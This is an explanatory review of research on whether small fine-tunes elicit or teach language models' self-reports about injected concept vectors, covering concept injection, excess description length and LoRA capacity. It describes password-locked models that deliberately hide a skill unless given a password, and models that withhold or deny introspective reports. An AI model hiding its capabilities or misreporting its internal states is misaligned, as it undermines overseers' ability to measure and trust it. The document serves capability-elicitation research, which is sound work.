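# Small elicitation fine-tunes versus teaching new skills in self-report experiments

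## Why a missing self-report is ambiguous

A self-report is a large language model's answer to a question about its own internal state, knowledge or behaviour. Many self-reports are poor because the model denies having an internal state or answers no better than chance. A brief round of extra training often makes the answers more accurate, but researchers disagree about why. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had (elicitation) or given it a new one (teaching).

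Suppose a researcher records the pattern of numbers that the word "bread" produces inside a model, adds this pattern to the model's internal processing during a conversation about something else, and asks whether the model notices anything. The model answers that it is an AI and has no thoughts to inspect. The researcher knows that this answer misses the added pattern, but the answer doesn't show whether the model could have given a better one.

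### Adding a concept to a model's activations

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Information passes between layers mainly through the residual stream, a long list of numbers at each token position. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it. In Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, the list has 5,376 entries and passes through 62 layers.

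An experimenter can add to the list as well. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, turned this into a test of self-report for Anthropic's Claude models; the work first appeared on the web in 2025. The technique, concept injection, starts from a prompt such as "Tell me about bread." Lindsey recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the model's answer, and subtracted the average of the same recording for 100 other words. The remainder is a concept vector, a list of numbers that stands for what sets bread apart from words in general:

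*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − average *h*(100 other words)

In the test itself the experimenter multiplies this vector by a strength α and adds it to the residual stream at the same layer while the model works on a different text:

*h* → *h* + α · *v*(bread)

At high strengths the concept takes over the model's answers, which is some evidence that the vector carries the intended meaning. The procedure is useful because it fixes the right answer in advance. In ordinary conversation nobody knows what a model should report about itself, so a true report and an invented one look alike.

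The model first reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Researchers score detection, which means reporting that there was an injection, separately from identification, which means naming the concept. The false positive rate is the share of trials without an injection in which the model claims one.

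A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false positive rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Gemma3-27B that had been pretrained to predict text but not post-trained to act as an assistant. It claimed to detect an injection into its activations in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so it said yes about equally often in both cases.

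Identifying an injected concept is less interesting than detecting the injection. If an experimenter adds a "bread" vector late in the network, it is unsurprising that the model outputs the word "bread". Detection requires more, because the model has to register that its internal state does not fit the rest of the context. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models and found many trials in which the model correctly reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Of the 4,733 wrong names that Qwen3-235B produced, 74.8% were "apple".

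### What Lindsey found

Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models with 50 words, varying the layer and the strength. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed an injected thought before the concept word appeared. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the newest and most capable of the nine, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine claimed one. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Affirmative answers did not become more common, so the vectors were not simply biasing the model towards yes.

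Controls closer to the original question give less clear results. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen3-235B that they could switch on the sensation of having hands, then injected ordinary concept vectors. At one setting, the model reported the sensation in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so there is still an effect, but part of the raw detection rate probably comes from a tendency to agree with whatever the experimenter proposes.

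Opus 4.1 failed in several ways in the other 80% of trials. At low strengths, it usually just denied any injection. Sometimes the injected concept clearly influenced the wording of the denial. With "ocean" injected, one answer denied any injected thought, then described the ocean as calm and undisturbed. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes used the concept word and only then remarked on it. Lindsey suggests that in some denials, a "refusal impulse" may have masked a working introspective mechanism.

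The grading treats all of these alike. Lindsey's instructions to the grader include an example of a failed answer in which the model says it has no thoughts or mental states and so cannot detect injected ones. Lederman and Mahowald put such statements in a separate category but still counted them as valid trials when computing detection rates. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts therefore gets the same score as a model that detects nothing.

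Lindsey set four criteria for what the paper calls introspective awareness. First, the model's description of its internal state must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its training data contained that sentence is accurate but not grounded. Third, the influence of the state on the description must be internal, which excludes a model that infers it is obsessed with bread from the three sentences about bread it has already written. Fourth, the model must have a metacognitive representation, meaning that it represents the fact about its state before or while reporting it. Saying "bread" because of an urge to say "bread" would not meet this criterion. Lindsey's evidence for this last property is indirect, since it rests on the idea that answering yes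 to a question about unusual thoughts seems to take a step beyond having one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models that reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections too, and neither could separate the two kinds of trial when given an option for each. If there is an ability to elicit, it may only be an ability to notice irregularity of any origin.

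Performance also depended on post-training in a way that capability did not explain. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Lindsey compared them with unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share the same pretraining but were post-trained to minimise refusals. Several of these variants detected injections well above their false positive rate, though others claimed injections that had not happened. Lindsey therefore suggested that a "lightweight process" of training for introspection might remove the differences caused by quirks of post-training and leave the differences in real capability. This would work only if light training removed reluctance without teaching anything new. If every model scored 90% afterwards, the earlier differences might have come from post-training quirks, or the training might have taught every model the same new skill.

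### Three explanations and what they predict

The training is usually a fine-tune, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning pairs each input with the answer the trainer wants and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. For injections, one example might be a trial with the "bread" vector added, paired with an answer that reports a thought about bread. Another might be a trial without a vector, paired with a denial. Researchers often leave the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For each weight matrix it modifies, the adapter has two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. Their shared dimension, the rank, controls the adapter's size. A square matrix with 5,376 rows holds about 28.9 million weights, and an adapter of rank 32 adds about 344,000, or 1.2%. Those added weights are still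 more than enough to encode a simple rule.

A model that fails the injection test before such a fine-tune may be withholding the report. It may compute everything a correct answer needs but have learned in post-training to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. When they suppressed the pattern of activity that drives refusals in Gemma3-27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained LoRA adapters for five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers. With one set of pairs, in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of human feelings and the rejected answer gave the usual denial, detection net of false positives rose in all five models. Pairs that rewarded only an emotional tone sharply increased false positives, so the content of the affirmation seems to matter more than its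 style.

If a model can already detect injected concepts but withholds its reports, very little training should be enough to elicit them, and the training examples need not include any injections. The model should then report every concept it could already detect, including those absent from training.

Alternatively, the activations may contain a latent signal, meaning information about the state that does not reach the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it. In the simplest version of the test, the probability of "yes" was only 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into the word probabilities they would give if that layer were the last.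 The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and dropped steeply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in both of their models. On injection trials that ended in "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection.

If nothing connects the signal to the answer, training must build that connection, using examples that pair the signal with the right words. General encouragement to talk about inner states should not be enough. But the missing connection may be simple, in which case a few examples would suffice, and the new connection should then work for any state that produces the same signal.

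The boundary between these two explanations is blurry. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three hypotheses for the drop in the last layers, none of which they tested. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities; text in which an AI reports on its own activations may be so rare in pretraining that the model is unlikely to give such an answer; or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". The first hypothesis describes a withheld report, while the other two are closer to a route that never formed.

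The remaining possibility is that there is no usable signal. An injected vector is always present in the activations, but the later layers may compute nothing that bears on whether the state is unusual. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B with 100 trials each. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others, including silk, mirrors and irony. When they injected "silk", the model gave an ordinary denial with no trace of the concept. A detection rate of zero is what we would expect if the later layers computed nothing relevant, but it does not prove this.

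Here training has to supply the computation itself. This probably takes more examples and works poorly on states unlike the trained ones, though neither is certain, because a crude detector is easy to learn. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring anything in the sense that interests Lindsey, and a model might learn it from a modest number of labelled trials.

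Suppose that fine-tuning on a few thousand trials raises a model's detection rate from 10% to 90%, with no false positives, on concepts that were absent from the training set. The training could have unblocked an existing report, created a new route from an old signal, or taught the model a new threshold for the vector's size, which would work whatever the concept. The accuracy alone would not show which of these had happened. Other researchers have fine-tuned models into accurate detectors of injections, and Macar and colleagues cite one such detector to support their view that the ability exists by default and is under-elicited. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their study because the training may supply a mechanism specific to the task.

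A failed fine-tune is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to self-report. Macar and colleagues found that their affirming pairs worked only with a training method that contrasts a better answer with a worse one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material often produced a model that claimed an injection whether or not there had been one. If they had tried only supervised fine-tuning, they might have concluded that the model had no ability to elicit.

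### Possessing an ability and exhibiting it

Much of this dispute is about what it means for a model to "already" have an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal working definition. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

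The definition fits some self-reports well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave a Qwen model a document explaining how a transformer could in principle access its earlier internal states. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document contains no information about which trials have an injection, so the model could not have used it to look up the answers. By this definition, the model had some ability to detect injections but did not show it under the plainer prompt.

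Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a prompt nobody has found might always do better, so a list of failed prompts never quite shows that the capability is missing. They also state that the definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. This exclusion is awkward for a self-report that appears only after training. Under a strict reading of the definition, a model that answers correctly after fine-tuning on four examples lacked the ability beforehand, and so did a model that needed 100,000, though most people would want to treat the two cases differently.

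Whether training elicits an ability or teaches it also depends on which stage of training is taken as the starting point. None of the purely pretrained Claude models that Lindsey tested detected injections above its false positive rate. Macar and colleagues traced the ability through the published training stages of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and found that it first appeared after direct preference optimization, a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They could reproduce the change with a LoRA adapter and 5,000 pairs drawn at random from that model's general-purpose data. This brief fine-tune contained no injections, which on the account above suggests that the model already had the ability but withheld the report. Yet when they compared the circuitry of Gemma3-27B before and after post-training, they concluded that post-training had probably developed the detection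 mechanism rather than only eliciting an existing one. The model "before training" in a self-report experiment has always had some training already, so an ability it has at that point may have been taught at an earlier stage.

Greenblatt and colleagues concede that with ordinary models it is unclear whether a fine-tune elicits a hidden capability or re-introduces it. They therefore built password-locked models, whose hidden skills the experimenter deliberately put there. For self-reports, one could try extending their definition of a reasonable prompt to training, and call a fine-tune reasonable when its examples do not themselves provide the ability. A thousand labelled injections would then fall somewhere between telling a model to imitate a translator and giving it a dictionary, depending on how much of the finished skill came from the labels.

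## How much information a fine-tune supplies

A sample-efficiency curve plots a model's performance on unseen cases against the number of training examples. If a model goes from chance to 90% after four examples, that suggests it could nearly do the task already. If it needs 10,000 examples, that suggests the training taught it the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) turns this intuition into a quantity measured in bits. Excess description length is the amount of generalizable information a model takes from its training labels, meaning information that helps it predict unseen labels.

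### From loss to bits

During supervised fine-tuning, a model gives every possible answer a probability. If the correct answer has probability *p*, the loss on that example, measured in bits, is

loss = −log₂ *p*

The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 3 bits at 12.5% and about 0.1 bits at 93%.

This number is also the length of a message. Two people with copies of the same model can agree on a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable answers. With the best such code, sending an answer of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so the better the model predicts the labels, the fewer bits it takes to send them.

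Donoway and colleagues explain the next step with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Alice has the training examples with their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained model and sends it. Both of them then train their copies on that example, and Alice encodes the second label with the updated model. They go on like this until Bob has all *n* labels. Bob's model is then identical to Alice's, although Alice never sent any weights. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, the whole message has length

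ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Memorisation cannot shorten the message, because Alice encodes each label before the model trains on it. Even if the model then memorises label 17 perfectly, all the bits Alice used to encode that label still count towards the message's length.

Some of these bits pay for things that no amount of training would make predictable. Even the final model needs some bits for a fresh label. If its average loss on test cases is *L*, then *n* fresh labels would cost *n* · *L*. Subtracting this leaves the excess description length:

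EDL = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* · *L* = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve of the first pass through the data and a horizontal line at the final test loss. More passes may lower *L*, but they do not lengthen the message, because Bob already has the labels.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected value cannot be negative as long as no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting breaks this condition and can make the value negative. The value is also close to zero both when the model was already as good as it was going to get and when it learned nothing, so a low value is informative only if performance improved.

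### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether someone has added a vector to its activations, and two versions of the model go through the same fine-tune.

One version could already make the report. Its loss is 3 bits on each of the first four examples and 0.1 bits on every later example, and its final test loss is also 0.1. Only the first four examples contribute:

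4 × (3 − 0.1) = 11.6 bits

The other version has to learn the skill. It starts by guessing, so its loss is 1 bit on each of the first 200 examples. It then improves to 0.5 bits for another 200 and ends at the same 0.1:

200 × (1 − 0.1) + 200 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 180 + 80 = 260 bits

The version with the skill starts with the higher loss because a model that confidently denies an injection has a higher loss on each "yes" than a model that is guessing. The 11.6 bits include the bits needed to undo that confidence.

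A researcher has to repeat the fine-tune with datasets of different sizes to see how the gain per example changes. The table assumes a single pass through the data in each case.

| Training examples | Skill already there: total bits | Per example | Skill taught: total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.6 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 11.6 | 0.06 | 100 | 0.50 |
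| 400 | 11.6 | 0.03 | 260 | 0.65 |
| 4,000 | 11.6 | 0.003 | 260 | 0.07 |

Donoway and colleagues propose these signatures. In elicitation, the total is small relative to the improvement, and the return per example falls as the dataset grows. In teaching, the total is large and the return per example rises for a while, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of what the skill requires. The invented losses fall in steps, but a real curve would be smoother.

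"Small relative to the improvement" refers to the ratio of the information supplied to the drop in loss per answer. For the first version, 11.6 bits divided by 2.9 bits per answer is 4. For the second, 260 bits divided by 0.9 bits per answer is 289. The ratio is roughly the number of examples over which the learning took place, so it carries much the same information as a sample-efficiency curve.

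The table also shows that whether a curve "rises first" depends partly on where the measurements begin, which weakens the rising phase as a test. The first version has a rising phase too, but it ends at the fourth example. With two or three examples, that version would not have improved yet, and its return would also be zero. A researcher whose smallest dataset has 100 examples would see only a fall.

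The result is also sensitive to small errors in the final test loss, because the formula multiplies that loss by the number of training examples. With 400 examples, an error of 0.03 bits in the test loss changes the result by 12 bits, which is more than the whole total for the version that already had the skill. Measuring a small total precisely therefore requires either a small training set or a very large test set.

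### Toy models, and what they imply for self-reports

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified learning problems to show what the measure does and doesn't detect. The problems all apply to self-report experiments, although they don't involve self-reports.

Suppose the labels are drawn at random from *k* options, independently of the inputs. No model can do better than a loss of log₂ *k* per label. A model that starts out giving each option the same probability has a loss of log₂ *k* on every training label and every test label, so the excess is zero however long the training lasts. Donoway and colleagues recommend this as a check, since a clearly positive excess should mean that there was something to learn.

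The proof assumes that the model starts near the right probabilities, and a model that almost always answers "no" doesn't. At the 0.3% probability of "yes" that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured after an injection, the loss is 8.4 bits on a "yes" label and almost zero on a "no" label. If half of the labels are "yes", the average is 4.2 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives both answers equal probability. Shuffling the labels removes any connection to the injections, but the model can still learn that half of the answers are "yes", which lowers its loss to 1 bit per answer. If this takes ten examples (an invented number) at the starting loss, the excess description length is about 32 bits. That is nearly three times the 11.6 bits of the invented elicitation, and none of it concerns the model's internal state.

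Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found the same overhead in a different setting. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly 704 bits. Before training, encoding a sequence with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B took 1,068 bits, because the model's predictions were suited to ordinary text. The adapter had to remove the 364-bit excess before any stored information could be measured.

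In a self-report experiment, the run with shuffled labels must use the same base rate of "yes" and the same starting model as the real run. The baseline is the shuffled run's result, which need not be zero. Alternatively, the researcher can first train the model to say "yes" at the right overall rate, then count only the information supplied by further training.

**Hypothesis collapse.** A single example can rule out many rules if the model is choosing among ones it already has. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules for answering a question, and only one of them gives "yes" for a particular example. The model then gives "yes" a probability of one eighth. If the label is "yes", it supplies 3 bits of information and rules out the other seven rules. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain how elicitation can work with very few examples.

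Their discussion slightly overstates the point, however. They write that the mutual information between a label and the underlying rule can be large even when the label has little entropy, but mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A yes/no label supplies at most one bit about the rule, averaged over the possible answers. A particular label can supply more only when the model considered that answer improbable, as happens when a model that habitually denies injections is given the label "yes".

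For such a model, the available rules might include "always deny", "always agree" and "report what is unusual". A trial with a vector, labelled "yes", rules out "always deny", and a trial with no vector, labelled "no", rules out "always agree". These two examples could in principle be enough to choose among the three rules, but they would not distinguish "report what is unusual" from "say yes if the activations are large", because both rules give the same answers on both trials.

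**Coverage.** Some skills consist of many parts that a model has to learn separately. Donoway and colleagues model this on a collector who gets coupons at random and wants the full set. With *K* parts, each of which lowers the loss by Δ once the model has seen it, the return per example after *n* examples is approximately

EDL / *n* ≈ Δ · (*K*/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

This rises to a peak of about 0.3 Δ near *n* = 1.79 *K*, then falls. The total levels off at *K* · Δ.

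If a model had to learn to detect 50 injected concepts one at a time, the return per example would peak at around 90 trials, and it would take about 225 trials on average to see every concept once. If a single detector worked for all 50, the model would have effectively one thing to learn, and the peak would come almost immediately. A late peak is therefore evidence that the model is learning concept by concept. An early peak is evidence of a general mechanism, but the model could have had that mechanism before the fine-tune or learned it during training.

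Rare cases also distort the total. If a rule applies to a fraction π of cases and learning it reduces the loss by Δ bits on each, the average loss falls by only π · Δ. For example, if 5% of the trials in an experiment involve a certain kind of state, and the fine-tune teaches the model from scratch to report that state, reducing the loss by 1 bit each time, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits per trial. This improvement is small because the state is rare, so it doesn't show that the model could already report it.

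**Format learning.** A fine-tune teaches a model how to phrase its answers as well as what to answer. The phrasing usually varies little and is quick to learn. Suppose every training answer reads "Yes, I notice an injected thought, and it is about bread", or a corresponding denial. If the unfamiliar wording accounts for 20 bits in each of the first ten examples (again an invented figure), it adds 200 bits to the total, and a report the model could already make looks like a new skill. Format can also make the learning of a new skill look like elicitation. In Donoway and colleagues' analysis, the quick gains from format can make the gain per example fall early, before the model has started to learn the skill itself.

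They therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. In the injection test, this means the "yes" or "no", ideally using only the relative probabilities of these two words, so that a model's tendency to begin with "As an AI" doesn't affect its score. The name of the concept needs a separate score. If a model guesses at random among 500 concepts, the name adds about 9 bits, so identification would outweigh detection in a combined score. Scoring only the answer removes the effect of the wording around it, but not the effect of a bias towards "no", because that bias changes the probability of the answer token itself.

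### Experiments on ordinary tasks

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) is the experimental companion to this theory. It covers several families and sizes of models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits brought out a large part of its best performance, and in many cases a single example supplied them. Teaching a model to do comparably well took orders of magnitude more information.

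The most useful experiments changed what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues summarise one in which they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured how much information a related task required. The earlier teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation. They also report that the excess description length fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels.

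This is good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the information a fine-tune must supply. A researcher whose self-report fine-tune needed little information wants to infer that the model already had the relevant knowledge. That inference also requires that new skills can rarely be taught with so little information. Experiments with arithmetic and reasoning provide little evidence about this, since those skills are hard to learn from nothing.

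An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), counted trained parameters instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic curve described the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families. Since the parameters were chosen at random, so few of them probably didn't contain the skill. More likely, they gave access to something in the rest of the network.

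### Few examples, few parameters and few bits

A fine-tune may be called "small" because it uses few training examples, changes few weights, or stores little new information in those weights. It can be small in one of these senses but not in another.

A fine-tuning example can contain almost any amount of information. A yes/no label supplies one bit to a model that considers both answers equally likely, so 1,000 labelled injection trials supply at most about 1,000 bits. A written explanation of how the model noticed the injection might contain a hundred bits or more. Two experiments with 1,000 examples each may therefore differ a hundredfold in how much information they supply.

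Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured examples, parameters and prompts on one scale, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using a particular model. The program may contain compressed training data, adapter weights or a compressed prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, raised the open model OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The best programs of medium length contained training data, and the longest always contained adapter weights, so changing few weights is often an inefficient way to supply information. These lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

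Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared training stages. A pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, and a skill can take few bits to bring out at one stage because an earlier stage supplied the information.

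The small size of a normal adapter doesn't rule out that a fine-tune taught the model something new. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter when they had to memorise random tokens. At 2 bits each, the roughly 344,000 weights of the rank-32 adapter in the earlier example could hold about 690,000 bits, nearly 700 times the information in 1,000 evenly balanced yes/no labels. This is a rough extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the margin is large.

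In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or 208 bits in total. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating correct answers, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. It is very unlikely that 208 bits could hold the information needed to teach arithmetic. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, though. Another set of results in the paper uses a baseline from other researchers, in which the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 91.8% for a 13-parameter version trained on harder problems.

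A small adapter can also work when the model underneath doesn't already have the skill. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze networks with entirely random weights, which have no skills to elicit, and trained only LoRA adapters on top. On nine benchmarks, the adapters recovered 96% to 100% of the performance of fully trained networks. However, the adapters were not always small, ranging from 0.5% to 40% of the parameters, and the tasks included simple classification. A random network is of little use on harder tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 1.1% on GSM8K from a randomly initialised OLMo3-7B, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained version.

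It therefore matters whether a self-report is more like school mathematics or simple classification. Detecting an injected vector with a yes/no answer could well be closer to classification. Describing an unfamiliar state accurately in words seems much harder to teach from scratch.

Even the number of bits in the finished adapter has no fixed relation to prior skill. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained adapters and then compressed them as far as possible while keeping 90% of the improvement on unseen data. The same mathematics dataset needed 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model of the same size, specialised in mathematics. If a low figure simply meant that the model already had the skill, the mathematics model would probably have needed fewer bits. The figures depend on the compression method,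 and 90% of the gain isn't the same amount of improvement in each model, so they don't refute the general link between prior knowledge and needing less information to learn. They do show that the number of bits depends on both the dataset and the model.

### Why cheap learning need not be elicitation

Suppose a trainer wants a model to answer "yes" whenever a prompt contains the word "zebra", a rule it has never followed. The model already represents the word and can already say "yes", so a few examples would probably be enough. The loss would drop quickly, the total information supplied would be small, and each further example would add less. This would count as elicitation by every signature above, even though the rule is new to the model.

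A self-report fine-tune could work the same way. Singh and colleagues' rule, which prints "my activations were altered" when a vector is large enough, only has to compare the vector's size with one threshold. If that size is easy to read from the later layers, a model could learn this rule as quickly as the rule about zebras. The fine-tune would supply the same number of bits as it would to a model that had noticed injections all along but had learned to deny them.

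In one reasonable sense, the model already had the ability, since all the parts of it were there. This resembles the case of a latent signal without a route to the answer. But in this sense, "elicitation" covers every rule that a model can learn easily, including rules that have nothing to do with knowing its own state. A fine-tune that supplies little information therefore doesn't show whether the model was monitoring itself beforehand. Donoway and colleagues state explicitly that their quantity measures improved prediction, regardless of the mechanism behind it.

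A high total is somewhat more informative. An ideal learner could pick one of a million abilities the model already has with about 20 bits. If a fine-tune absorbs several hundred bits through the answer token alone, after allowing for the base rate of "yes", it has probably done more than choose an existing ability. But gradient descent isn't an ideal learner and can waste a lot of examples. If the trainer in the invented elicitation had used a much lower learning rate, the model might have needed 40 examples instead of four to get from 3 bits to 0.1. The total would then have been 116 bits instead of 11.6 for the same model and skill.

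Donoway and colleagues prove this dependence on the training algorithm and consider it desirable, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it means a total can't be compared with a fixed limit that separates elicitation from teaching. The effect can be large. With the same 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues got 91% from reinforcement learning and only 83% from supervised fine-tuning, which needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues trained one adapter design on three-digit addition with both methods. At about the same accuracy, the supervised version had stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement-learning version about 57.

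A more immediate obstacle for self-reports is that the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues say that preference optimization and reinforcement learning need further work. The fine-tune that worked for Macar and colleagues used preference pairs, which contain a better and a worse answer but no label to encode, so the current formula doesn't apply to it.

A poor result after training can also hide useful learning. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems whose final answers were correct but whose worked explanations came from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the adapter, without further training, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above that of the original model. The update had contained a useful part all along, but a larger harmful part had masked it. The excess description length of such a fine-tune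 could be negative, because the final test loss would be higher than the loss at the start, even though the model had learned something useful.

Bit counts are most informative for comparing fine-tunes that share the same data, learning rate and scoring. Such a comparison can show that one model learns a report with fewer bits than another, and the researcher can then look for the reason. Running the same recipe on a password-locked model helps establish how many bits elicitation should take, because the experimenter hid the skill in that model and so knows it is present.

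## Fine-tuning models whose skill is known to be hidden

A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model otherwise. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models, then tried to recover the hidden skill through further training without the password. Since the skill is known to be there, their results give a rough idea of how many examples elicitation takes.

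### Building a lock and scoring its removal

In one half of the training data for a password lock, the prompts contain the password and the answers come from a strong model. In the other half, the prompts lack the password and the answers come from a weak model. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password in 80% of the weak half's prompts, so that an unusual sentence alone would not unlock the model. They had first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task.

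They did this for four realistic tasks, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Locked model | Good demonstrations | Number needed to recover most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-7B Coder | Solutions by GPT-4 | One to a few |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | DeepSeek-7B Math | Solutions by GPT-4 | One to a few |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | DeepSeek-7B Coder | Reference explanations | Levels off early, well below the ceiling |
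| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Correct answers | A few hundred |

The problems for the lock, for the recovery and for the final test did not overlap. The locked model's score with the password is the ceiling, and its score without the password is the floor. Recovery can then be expressed as a share of the gap between them:

recovery = (score after the fine-tune − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

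An ordinary model's performance before fine-tuning gives a lower bound on its ability, but the upper bound is unknown. If a fine-tune raises the model's detection of injected concepts from 10% to 60%, nobody can tell whether it brought out all of a hidden ability, brought out only part of one, or taught the model some of the skill.

### One demonstration or several hundred

On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked hardly better than four, and one was often enough to recover most of the gap. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. A model that guesses among four options has a 1 in 256 chance of getting four questions right, but with yes/no questions the chance is 1 in 16, so many irrelevant rules will fit four yes/no labels.

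Some of the difference may come from the training settings. Greenblatt and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for MMLU than for the other tasks, which probably increased the number of examples it needed. Training on few examples can also still involve many updates. When the model had a single demonstration, it went over it between 256 and 1,024 times, and the researchers picked the stopping point with the best test score.

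Self-reports in injection experiments are often just "yes" or "no", so MMLU is a closer comparison than programming. If a model needed 300 labelled trials before it reported injections accurately, that would be about as many examples as were needed on MMLU to restore a skill the model certainly had, even though it would look like teaching next to the programming results. Three hundred four-way labels can carry up to 600 bits, so even a large excess description length wouldn't rule out elicitation when answers are this short.

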